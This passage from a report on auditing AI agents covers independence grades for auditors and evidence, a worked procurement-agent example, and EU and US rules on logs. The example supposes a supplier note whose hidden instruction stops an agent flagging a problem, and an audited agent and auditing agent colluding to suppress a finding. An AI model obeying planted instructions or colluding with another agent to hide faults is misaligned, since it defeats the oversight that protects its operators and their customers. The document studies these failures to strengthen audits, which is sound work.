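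An unrelated auditor may also read the same bad data as the agent. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that different models can belong to a single "fault domain" if they all rely on the same corrupted index or faulty tool. This is a good reason for grade 3 to require a separate route to the data. A simple hand-written program shares no model with the agent, but if it reads the timber payment through the operator's connector, it gets any errors the connector returns.

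A human reviewer counts as grade 3 for any check they repeat, because people share none of the listed components with an agent. Kohli's estimates partly support this. Panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models, but people still tend to find the same cases difficult.

### Four audits of a procurement agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to a hypothetical agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts, and flags mismatches. They consider four faults. In the first, a hidden instruction in a supplier's note stops the agent from flagging a problem. In the second, a duplicate invoice arrives with altered payee details. In the third, an operator rewrites the log of flagged problems. In the fourth, the audited agent and an auditing agent collude to suppress a finding.

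For each fault, they multiply three values:

`detection = reporting(P) × catching(S, fault) × gate(E, fault)`

Reporting is the probability that the auditor discloses a fault it has found, and is set at 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 for the four P grades. Catching is the rate from the S scale, except that at grade 3 a fixed matching rule finds every duplicate invoice. The gate is 1 if the evidence is good enough to reveal that kind of fault and 0 if it isn't. The hidden instruction and the duplicate invoice need E of at least 1, and the other two faults need at least 2. At that level the evidence itself shows that a log was rewritten, so detection of a rewritten log depends only on whether the auditor reports it.

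| Audit | Grades | Overall | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model, provider logs | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, provider logs | (3, 3, 1) | 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, separate technology, attested records | (1, 3, 3) | 1 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
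| External firm, separate technology, attested records | (2, 3, 3) | 2 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |

The internal audit on provider logs uses a separate team, a second agent and a log that the audited agent can't edit, which many companies would consider sensible. But an instruction that fools the first agent will probably fool another built on the same model, so the second agent adds very little. The 5.9% covers only that agent's contribution, because the calculation assumes the human team can't find faults on its own. A team that also checked a sample of invoices by hand would do better.

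The regulator's auditor has the best possible grades for P and S, and finds every duplicate invoice. Its worst-case score is still zero because someone who wants to escape detection can choose the fault. Suppose the operator deletes the flag on a bad payment before the auditor arrives. The auditor can legally demand the log but receives the altered one, and better technology can't help because the log no longer contains anything to find. In the formula, the gate is 0, and multiplying it by perfect scores for P and S gives 0.

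For a rewritten log, this reasoning holds as long as the auditor has only the provider's log, but a regulator's auditor could ask the bank for its statement and find the bad payment there. The rubric handles such outside records awkwardly. Its grading procedure gives a 3 or a 2 to records that pass certain cryptographic checks, a 1 to provider logs and a 0 to anything else. Read literally, this gives a bank statement a 0, and since the weakest record sets the grade, relying on the statement would lower the grade of the whole audit. The general definition of E, as the strongest adversary that the evidence survives, would treat the statement much more sensibly, because neither the agent nor the operator can alter the bank's books.

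The zero for secret coordination is less well supported, because Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that such coordination leaves no usable trace in ordinary logs. A careless pair of agents might well leave one.

The two audits with attested records differ only in who performs them. The worst case is 51.6% for an internal team and 77.3% for an external firm, entirely because the firm is modeled as reporting 90% of what it finds and the internal team 60%. Ghanem and Al-Bander contrast the internal team with an external firm that uses the agent's own model on tamper-evident records. That audit is graded (2, 0, 2), and its worst case is 8.9%. On these figures, an in-house team with separate technology does about six times as well in the worst case as an outside firm with the same blind spots as the agent.

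That is a useful warning to anyone who equates independence with hiring outsiders, but the internal team's advantage depends on how honestly it reports. If its managers let it report only one finding in ten, its worst case would fall to about 8.6% and the advantage would disappear. Such pressure is most likely when a finding would embarrass the company.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

The procurement case includes no experiment. Its computer simulation uses the case's own formulas, so it can confirm that the code is correct but not that the formulas describe real audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and say that readers shouldn't quote the percentages as expected detection rates for any real system.

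They also report that the 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% as the share of common misses runs from 0.80 to 0.95 and the probability of reporting from 0.4 to 0.8. The results depend even more on the value for S grade 3, which rests on the assumption that a mixture of models from several vendors almost eliminates shared misses, although results from the nine-model panel suggest otherwise. If such a mixture is no better than a single model from another vendor, the external firm's worst case drops from 77.3% to 45.8% and the internal team's from 51.6% to 30.6%. Both still score higher than the internal audit on provider logs, which remains at zero, but by much less.

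Another objection concerns the claim that adding similar auditors is futile. Taiko Toeda, who reproduced the calculations from the published code, pointed out that two models may both miss a fault because it is hard to find, rather than because they share a component. Toeda's alternative gives each fault its own difficulty and matches the same data on pairs of auditors. With nine auditors, 4.64% of faults would escape all of them under common causes, but only 0.94% would under varying difficulty.

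Ghanem and Al-Bander accepted the point, and now describe their floor on escaped faults as the highest that the data allow. Because data on pairs of auditors can't settle the matter, they propose planting known faults in test agents, auditing those agents at each S grade, and including panels of at least three auditors. Until someone does this, a company can't tell whether it gains anything by paying for a fifth similar auditor.

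The model also doesn't penalize false alarms. An auditor that flagged every invoice would catch every fault, but the furniture maker's staff would have to investigate hundreds of legitimate payments. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore publish their false alarm rate alongside their detection rate, wherever someone has measured them.

### When a lower grade means a better audit

The grades can also rank audits in the wrong order. The internal team at (1, 3, 3) has an overall grade of 1 and fails the suggested minimum for high-risk uses, yet its worst case of 51.6% is better than the 45.8% for an audit that just meets that minimum at (2, 2, 2). It is also slightly better than the 50.9% for the safety-critical minimum of (3, 2, 3). The regulator's auditor using provider logs also has an overall grade of 1, but its worst case is zero.

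The 64 possible combinations of grades form 1,158 pairs with different overall grades. In the model, the audit with the higher overall grade has a better worst case in 70.5% of these pairs, the same worst case in 24.2% and a worse one in 5.4%. Nearly all the ties are between audits that both score zero.

These errors arise because a 2 for P and a 2 for S don't represent equal amounts of anything. The numbers only rank levels within one scale, but the lowest-grade rule compares them across scales. Suppose someone split P grade 1 into two levels, one for teams that report to the same manager and one for teams that report to the board. The external firm would move from 2 to 3 on P, and its audit's overall grade would rise from 2 to 3 although nothing about the audit had changed.

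Even within the model, the part with the lowest grade may not be the weakest. In an audit graded (1, 2, 3), the internal team has the lowest grade and reports 60% of what it finds, but the technology catches only 50.9% of missed faults.

Ghanem and Al-Bander reply that auditors should always publish the three separate grades and treat the overall grade as a summary. They also compared the lowest-grade rule with alternatives. Measured against the worst case, averaging the grades overstates an audit's independence in 92.2% of the combinations, while taking the lowest grade overstates it in 26.6%. Multiplying the grades overstates it in 15.6% but understates it in 34.4%, compared with 23.4% for the lowest grade. They keep the lowest-grade rule mainly because readers can understand it and see which scale determined the overall grade.

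That is a fair defence of using the grade as a label, but a weak defence of using it as a pass mark, because a regulator who required (2, 2, 2) would reject the internal team and accept an audit that scores worse under the model. Ghanem and Al-Bander agree that the overall grade isn't reliable enough to be used alone as a threshold, and they describe their minimums as placeholders.

None of the four faults requires an E of 3, the top of the scale, so the model gives attested records no advantage over witnessed ones. Attested records gain an advantage when Ghanem and Al-Bander add a fifth fault, in which the provider invents a record before the log commits to it. Every audit with an E of 2 or less, including the high-risk minimum, then falls to zero in the worst case.

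### Intact records of part of the work

A record can earn the highest E grade and still mislead readers because it covers less than they suppose. Ghanem and Al-Bander added a remedy for this after Joel Hillier, whose company Certisyn provides verification services, applied their grades to its own records. Certisyn computes digests of public web pages to detect changes. In 4,734 observations of 3,413 addresses, it had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. A digest of a truncated page can be correct, signed, witnessed and attested without covering the rest of the page.

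The revised proposal therefore requires each important record to carry a scope declaration stating whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the auditor left out and why. A record without this declaration can support conclusions only about the part the auditor observed, whatever its E grade. The audit report also gives the share of important records that have a scope declaration. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep scope out of the grades because the completeness of an observation doesn't determine how well it is protected from tampering.

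*The Coverage Attestation Profile (CAP-1)* (Hillier, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, develops the idea in much more detail. An auditor who examined the agent's March payments would state how many were eligible, where that number came from and how many it examined. The number may come from an outside catalogue, a count whose method the auditor describes, or merely the auditor's own assertion. The auditor must list each unexamined payment with a reason from a fixed set, such as a policy decision, a failed check or a limit on the auditor's authority.

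If an auditor examines 37 of 40 payments, reporting only that count doesn't show whether the other three were outside the assignment or made the software crash. Hillier would reject the report until it accounted for each of the three. If any check failed or couldn't start, the auditor could not call the examination complete. PCI's programme for security scans of card-payment systems has similarly treated incomplete scans as inconclusive rather than clean since 2006.

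These declarations have the same weakness as any other statement by an interested party. Hillier warns that a report can follow every rule and still be entirely false, because the rules test only whether it is internally consistent. The same caution applies to Certisyn, which awarded itself grade 2 for both P and E. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe this as a claim at P grade 0 about P grade 2.

Declared scope also covers only what the auditor examined, not what the platform failed to record. *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), another Internet-Draft, treats gaps in the examination and gaps in the record as separate problems. For example, if an operator made 41 payments but logged only 40, an auditor who relies on the log instead of the bank statement can examine all 40 and declare the scope honestly, but still miss the unlogged payment.

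## What AI law and standards require of logs and auditors

An operator that left a payment out of its log would probably breach its contract with the furniture maker, but it might not break any AI law. The EU AI Act's binding rules on logs cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. Most other texts on agent logs are voluntary guidance or unfinished drafts.

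### Which agents count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a product regulated by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Article 6(2) covers a system with a use listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment or law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains.

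Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is used for, not on how much it can do without supervision. Annex III does not include paying suppliers, so an agent sold only for that purpose is outside the high-risk rules, however large the payments. If the furniture maker used another agent to screen job applicants, that agent would almost certainly be high-risk.

Many platforms sell one agent for any office work, which makes classification harder. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) start from the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, contracts and sales materials. If those materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough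 if the advertising promotes it. On this reading, the agent that pays the timber invoice could be high-risk because the same product can also screen applicants. The guidelines are a consultation draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft assesses complex and agentic systems as a whole, so an operator could not avoid the high-risk category by dividing the screening among several agents. Having a manager approve every rejection would not avoid it either, because the draft treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems rather than a reason to exempt them.

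A clear exclusion can also move the duties to the customer. Suppose the operator forbids hiring uses in all its materials, but the furniture maker adapts the agent to screen applicants. Under Article 25, a customer that changes a system's intended purpose in this way can become its legal provider, and would then have to ensure that the system keeps logs. The original provider must normally help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The furniture maker would then be responsible for a logging system that it cannot change or inspect.

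### The logging duties did not begin in August 2026

The EU has changed the date when the logging duties begin, but many compliance guides give the original date, 2 August 2026. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, used that date, which was correct at the time, and listed proof of log retention among the gaps that smaller companies would miss before it.

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. It deferred the first three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The deferred sections include Article 12 on logging (Section 2) and Articles 19 and 26 on keeping logs (Section 3). The regulation did not change the wording of these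 articles.

Article 43, which covers assessing whether a system complies, is in the fifth section, so its start date did not move. This makes little difference for now, because the requirements to be assessed do not yet apply.

According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already on the market at the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant-screening agent launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging duties until its design changed significantly. An operator that replaces the underlying model every few months may find it hard to rely on this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

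The 2026 regulation also lets the Commission limit the logging requirements for some Annex I products if other EU product law already protects people at least as well. Machinery is now handled separately, so if the furniture maker bought a saw with an AI safety component, the logging rules would come from the machinery regulation. The Commission has to extend that regulation by August 2028 to reflect the AI Act's requirements.

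### What a log must contain

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. How much the log must capture depends on the system's intended purpose.

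Only one kind of system has a list of minimum contents. The full text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page shows that logs of remote biometric identification must include:

- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input that produced a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Applicant screening has no such list, so a provider could conclude that its log need not identify the manager who approved a rejection. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 requires events to be recorded but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

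### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires them to keep.

Both duties have the same limit. In the text that activeMind.legal reproduces for providers, and in the European Commission's *Article 26* for deployers, the obligation extends only to logs "under their control". What this means depends on how the customer gets its agent:

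- If the furniture maker runs the agent on its own machines, it controls the logs and must keep them.
- If it uses an agent that the platform operator both provides and hosts, the operator must keep them. The furniture maker may have nothing under its control, and Article 26 gives it no right to demand a copy.
- If a software firm provides the agent but runs it on another company's platform, the logs may be under the control of a company that is neither the provider nor the deployer. Neither article would then apply to the company that actually has the records.

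The provider of a high-risk system could close the last gap by contract, because Article 25 requires it to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. The article does not specifically mention logs, but a careful provider would use the agreement to obtain them.

None of these articles requires tamper evidence or storage independent of the provider. An ordinary file that the provider's administrators can edit could satisfy Article 12. Article 15 requires cybersecurity, including protection against unauthorised third parties, but a provider's own staff are not third parties. NIST's AU-9 control has a similar limitation.

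A law that covers everything from cameras to recruitment software could reasonably leave out technical methods, since a rule requiring hash chains might become outdated. That argument is weaker for rules about who holds the logs. Whether a company under investigation may hold the only copy of the evidence is a question about power and incentives, and the answer does not change with each new generation of software.

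The Act's minimum is also lower than the one Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest. They rate logs controlled by the provider at 1 on their evidence scale, and their provisional minimum for high-risk uses is 2. A provider could comply fully with the logging articles and still have records too weak for the kind of audit Ghanem and Al-Bander propose.

### Most providers may assess themselves

Article 43 determines who must assess whether a high-risk system meets the requirements, including the one on logging, before the system goes on sale. A notified body is an outside organisation that national authorities have approved to do these assessments.

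| System | Logging rules apply from | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | The provider or a notified body if the provider has applied the official standards in full; otherwise a notified body |
| Other Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Annex I products | 2 August 2028 | Whoever the relevant product law requires |
| An agent sold only for paying suppliers | Outside these rules | Nobody |

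For the non-biometric uses, the provider follows the Annex VI procedure, which "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (European Commission, *Article 43*). The provider checks its own quality management system, then examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the system complies (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*). After a substantial modification, the provider must do a new assessment, again by itself. This would score 0 or 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of who controls the auditor, depending on whether a separate team does the work.

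The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses without new legislation from Parliament and the Council. It would first have to consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

A notified body assesses whether a system's design and documentation meet the Act's requirements, so even it would not do the job of the auditor who investigates the timber payment. A later dispute over one rejected applicant would raise different questions, such as whether the log contains every decision and whether anyone changed it.

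The 2026 regulation names agents only in an administrative list. Notified bodies apply for approval by type of technology, and a new Annex XIV includes "Agentic AI" among the emerging types. The listing helps authorities decide which bodies are competent to assess agents, but it does not make an agent high-risk or require an outside assessment.

### When the EU can appoint an outside auditor

The same regulation makes the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the sole supervisor of a provider when one company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. Exceptions include Annex I products, critical infrastructure and certain systems from financial institutions. The AI Office would supervise the applicant-screening agent's provider if the agent ran on the provider's own model, but national authorities would normally do so if the provider had licensed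 another company's model.

According to the Future of Life Institute text, the AI Office may:

- order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance
- demand access to its systems and explanations of them
- enter its premises, copy records and question staff
- appoint independent external experts and auditors

These powers come closer to an independent audit than anything in Articles 12, 19, 26 or 43. An auditor appointed by the AI Office doesn't depend on the operator for the job, and the operator faces fines if it supplies false or incomplete information. But the AI Office may choose not to appoint anyone, and its auditors would still start from whatever records the operator had kept. A retention order can prevent future deletion, but it cannot recover a missing entry or prove that an existing one is genuine.

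The AI Office has five years from an infringement to impose a penalty, but a provider may be entitled to delete its logs after six months. Unless an early order requires the provider to keep them, the evidence could be gone long before the five years are up.

When a high-risk system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment and the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body. In practice, this should mainly affect biometric systems. The provider pays the notified body directly, although the body acts on the Commission's behalf. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale has no grade for this arrangement, because a 2 applies when the audited company both hires and pays the auditor, and a 3 when a third party does both. The arrangement is better than letting the provider choose the assessor, because the provider could not reward leniency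 with another assignment.

### The standards that should fill the gaps

The Act relies on harmonised standards to turn its general requirements into technical detail. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

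The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Until it is final, providers have to decide for themselves what Article 12 requires, and a customer could enforce little through a draft clause on protecting logs. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project on AI system logging, but following an ISO standard does not by itself create the presumption of conformity. That presumption comes only from a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published.

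Until the delayed standards are finished, or the Commission issues common specifications in their place, providers of biometric systems must use a notified body. Once the standards exist, a provider that has applied them in full may assess itself instead. Finishing the standards could therefore reduce the amount of outside assessment.

The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the logging requirement and the deployer's duties. Those guidelines could recommend tamper-evident logs or custody of logs by an outside party, but could not require either.

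ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures companies use to manage their AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it requires these bodies to be impartial, which corresponds to their scale for who controls the auditor. In their comparison, it covers neither technology shared between the auditor and the audited party nor tamper-resistant evidence. A certificate also applies to the management system as a whole, so an operator could hold one from an impartial body while keeping the only copy of its agents' logs.

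### What voluntary guidance and internet drafts ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a form of separation of duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says providers should define and assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Their management bodies should ensure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is a sensible division within a company, and the assurance role resembles internal audit. But the Code is voluntary and concerns large-scale risks from models, and this division of responsibilities does not give customers an independent copy of an agent's records.

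In the United States, NIST's controls for separating duties and protecting audit information are voluntary for private companies, as is its 2026 incident guidance with the NSA and CISA. Two newer NIST documents were still initial public drafts in September 2026, and neither settles what an agent's audit record should contain. Zhao and colleagues report that one, AI 300-1, covers documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. That omission is significant because, to show that the agent in use is the one a company documented, an auditor needs to identify the model, its tool definitions, and controls such as the approval gate. Two agents with the same model can behave very differently if only one has to wait for approval.

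The other draft, AI 200-2, covers evaluation and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. For example, a high score on a test of spotting excessive permissions may not predict performance on the furniture maker's own systems. Zhao has asked NIST to have evaluators name exactly what they evaluated, and to have developers document the versions of an agent's tools along with its model.

According to Zhao and colleagues, version 00 of the IETF draft on agent identity, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, requires audit records to be tamper-evident, which the AI Act does not. It also requires seven minimum fields, so that an investigator can reconstruct what an agent did and under what authority. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, which puts it a step ahead of the individual proposals by Sharif and Mih, but it is still unfinished. Its "MUST" requirements apply only to people who want to claim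 that their software follows the draft.

The seven fields would still leave a serious gap in the record of the timber payment, because they include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. In its 2026 list of the main risks in agentic applications, OWASP does ask companies to log those details. An operator that followed both texts would have a much more useful record than one that followed the IETF draft alone.

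The draft is stricter about approvals than many current products. A click in the agent's own interface counts as authorization only if it is tied to a permission from a separate authorization server. But each deployment sets its own policy and compliance criteria, so an auditor cannot tell from the draft alone whether an €18,400 payment needed a manager's approval.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes a voluntary AI Controls Matrix (2025) with 243 control objectives. Two of them are to have independent assessments at least once a year and to protect audit logs. A company could meet both by hiring an outside assessor to inspect logs that never leave its own systems.

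### Audit duties in American state and city law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing new models. The law as signed does not require them to hire an auditor, and it does not specify who keeps the logs of customers' agents.

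New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use a covered automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. This comparison can expose a pattern of discrimination, but the law does not require anyone outside the vendor to hold the record of a particular applicant's rejection. If that applicant sued, the vendor could have the only log and be able to edit it.

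## When a separate organisation or legal entity is needed

A hiring tool's vendor could respond to complaints about its control of the log by setting up a subsidiary to keep it. The vendor would still control the log, because it would own the subsidiary and could tell it what to do, even though the subsidiary would be a legally separate company with its own name, directors and contracts.

### A separate company can still take orders

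Since *Salomon v Salomon* in 1897, English law has treated a company as a separate person from its owner, even when the owner controls it completely. Aron Salomon sold the family boot business to a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares and six relatives held the rest. When the company failed, its liquidator argued that the company was only Salomon under another name. The House of Lords disagreed, so Salomon did not have to pay the company's debts.

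An audit subsidiary would have only limited independence from the platform operator, because the operator could still fund it, staff it and choose its directors. The directors would owe their duties to the subsidiary, so they could lawfully refuse to falsify a record, but the operator could then replace them.

A regulator can license a separate company and later withdraw the licence, and a company with its own assets may outlast its parent's bankruptcy. But these benefits of incorporation do little for a customer if the company does whatever the operator asks.

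The furniture maker is also a legal entity that the operator doesn't control, so if it can keep its own copy of the records, it may not need a new company.

### Terms that decide who is in control

Whether an audit operator could refuse the platform operator depends mostly on five terms, which a customer can check before signing.

| Question | The platform operator keeps control if | The separation is effective if |
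|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays? | It chooses the audit operator and can withhold the fee | The customer, an insurer or a regulator chooses and pays |
| Who holds the keys and administrator rights? | Its engineers can log in to the audit store or sign records | Only the audit operator's staff can |
| Who can end the contract? | It can, at short notice | Ending the contract needs the customer's consent, and old records stay in place |
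| What access is enforceable? | The auditor has to ask it for each file | The auditor can get the records directly, and a court or regulator can enforce that right |
| What happens on insolvency? | The store closes when it stops paying | Someone has paid for storage in advance, and a named successor takes over the records |

Administrator rights are easy to overlook because they may not appear in the contract. Suppose the audit company has its own board and an outside source of income but rents its storage and staff login system from the platform operator. An engineer at the operator could reset an audit administrator's password and then delete records under the administrator's name.

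An operator that can end an auditor's contract at thirty days' notice can punish an unwelcome finding without altering any records. That power can influence the auditor even if the operator never uses it.

Audit records are at risk if either the platform operator or the audit operator becomes insolvent. If the platform operator fails, whoever winds it up will work for its creditors and may see no reason to keep paying for old logs, just when the furniture maker needs them to support its claim. If the audit operator fails, another organisation has to take over the records, and someone has to retire the signing keys so that a buyer can't use them. An audit operator that is a subsidiary of the platform operator faces both risks at once, because its parent is probably its main source of income.

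### Two precedents that let the check stay inside the company

IEC 61508, the safety standard from which Ghanem and Al-Bander borrowed the beta factor, also grades the independence of the people who assess a safety system. For design and construction, the 2010 edition bases the minimum on the system's safety integrity level, a scale from 1 to 4 for how reliably it must work:

- At level 1, an independent person is enough.
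- At level 2, the assessor is an independent person or department.
- At level 3, the assessor is an independent department or organisation.
- At level 4, only an independent organisation will do.

At levels 2 and 3, the stricter option is more appropriate if the design is complex or novel, or if the developers have little experience with similar designs. Agent platforms meet most of these conditions, so an operator following the standard would usually have to choose the stricter option.

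The standard defines an independent organisation by its separate management and resources, and a note allows a suitably separate body inside a large company to act as the assessor even at level 4. This is reasonable for a factory's emergency stop, because the company will be in serious trouble if the stop fails, whoever assessed it. It is less reasonable for audit records, because an operator may be better off if nobody finds the entry that proves its liability.

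Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires securities brokers to preserve business records, including trades and messages. For many years, a broker that stored them electronically had to use a write-once format and give an outside party the means to download them. The outside party promised the SEC in writing to hand over the records if the broker did not. It didn't have to store them, but the broker could not keep the records from the SEC by refusing to cooperate.

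In October 2022, the SEC added an alternative to each requirement. A broker may replace write-once storage with a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, and that can recreate the original record. A senior executive of the broker who has access to the records may give the undertaking instead of an outsider. Industry groups had argued that the outsider's access was a security risk.

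When a broker keeps records on another company's servers, the rule normally requires the host to promise to let the SEC examine the records and to supply copies. Since 2022, if the broker can reach the records without the host's help, the host may instead promise only not to obstruct the SEC or a trustee who is liquidating the broker. The host may be an affiliate of the broker, so the rule protects access without requiring separate ownership.

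An executive's promise is credible here because the SEC can inspect and punish the broker. The furniture maker has no such powers over its platform operator, so accepting the same promise in place of an outside copy would be unwise.

Neither version of the rule helps recover a record that never reached the store. In December 2021, the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $125 million because employees had discussed business by text and WhatsApp on personal phones, and the firm had not kept the messages.

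### Two precedents that require an outsider

The EU went further with derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Under Regulation 648/2012 (EMIR), the parties must report each contract to a trade repository by the next working day. The repository runs a central database and must be a legal person established in the EU and registered with the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). It keeps the records for at least ten years after the contracts end. If it also sells services such as trade matching, it must run them separately from the database.

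Here the purpose of the legal entity is to give ESMA a company to register, inspect, fine and close. A repository that loses its registration must arrange for its data to move to another one, so the regulation also covers what happens to the records if the company shuts down.

The regulation does not require repositories to be independent of the financial industry. DTCC, whose subsidiary runs one of the largest, is owned by the firms that use its services. Duplicate reporting provides part of the protection. When two banks trade with each other, both report the contract, so if one bank later changed its report, the two reports would no longer match. A separate entity can still do its job badly. In 2016, ESMA fined DTCC's repository €64,000 after the delay between reporting and regulators' access to new data grew from two days to 62.

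Web browsers require an outside record even though no law does. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority, and a dishonest or hacked authority could issue one to an impostor. Chrome and Apple's Safari therefore reject a new public certificate unless it comes with signed promises from the operators of public logs to record it. A certificate valid for up to 180 days needs two promises and one valid for longer needs three, from at least two different operators in either case.

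A certificate authority may run one of the logs, as Let's Encrypt and DigiCert do, but requiring a second operator ensures that it doesn't run all of them. Until 2022, Chrome required one of the logs to be Google's, which made every authority depend on the company that also wrote the browser. The newer policy lets authorities use logs from other operators instead.

The browsers' method could be especially valuable for agents because it makes an unlogged certificate useless. If the furniture maker's bank refused any agent payment that lacked a signed promise from an outside log, the operator could not make a payment and leave it out of the log. That would protect the log's completeness as well as its integrity, but only for payments, and only if banks agreed to check for the promise.

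### How to appoint and pay an outside auditor

An auditor has to understand the agent, unlike a log operator, which can be independent without understanding what it stores. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for outside auditors of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. It covers model safety, not payments, but most of its rules would also suit an agent platform.

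They rule out internal audit departments as too close to management to provide credible assurance. They also argue that an auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because the auditor may still hope that a favourable report will bring more work. Letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries.

One safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt this would work for frontier AI, since there are so few companies to audit. Auditors of agent platforms have many more potential clients, so they might find a limit easier to meet.

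A better remedy is for someone else to pay for the audit, such as insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers in high-stakes sectors, or the whole industry through a levy. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Any of these arrangements could reach Ghanem and Al-Bander's top P grade if the payer also appointed the auditor and the auditor's access was enforceable. But there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends research instead of choosing one, with progress by the end of 2026.

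The proposal adds several rules for individual auditors and their firms:

- A public register lists auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.
- People who move between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction, wait out a cooling-off period before working on that company's audits.
- Audit firms keep consulting and similar services strictly apart from their audits.
- Lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company, and everyone else on the team discloses theirs.

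The limit on an auditor's other services matters a great deal for logs, because a firm that had designed the operator's recorder would be reluctant to report that the recorder fails to log some payments.

Strict independence rules could leave too few qualified people, because many experts have worked for AI companies or own shares in them. *Frontier AI Auditing* would therefore let a recent employee work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit. The subcontractor could then end up running the audit, with the lead auditor in charge in name only. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings should discourage this, and signatures have improved results in financial auditing.

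The AEF-1 standard, from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, already requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In one hypothetical case, the company under evaluation offers an evaluator a job at four times the salary while the evaluation is still going on. A cooling-off period would deal with that offer, provided it also covered moves from the auditor to the company.

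Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator who wants the company to invite them back has a conflict of interest even without shares, a fee or a job offer, and no register of interests would show it. Brundage and colleagues recognise the same pressure and note that mandatory audits and standard contract terms reduce it in other fields.

### What access should include

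*Frontier AI Auditing* would let an auditor examine incident reports, internal risk assessments and decision logs, and interview staff. The auditor would do sensitive work on monitored devices or at the company's offices. The company should not be able to watch or influence the auditor's tests, because it could then prepare for them.

The access agreement should specify what the auditor may see and when the company may restrict or withdraw access. An independent mediator would settle disputes quickly. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a conclusion against it, known as an adverse inference. Zhao and colleagues would instead call a claim "undecidable" when a record is missing. That verdict more accurately reflects what the evidence proves, but it could benefit an operator that withholds a damaging log. An adverse inference removes that benefit, but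 it would be unfair if the record had been lost by accident.

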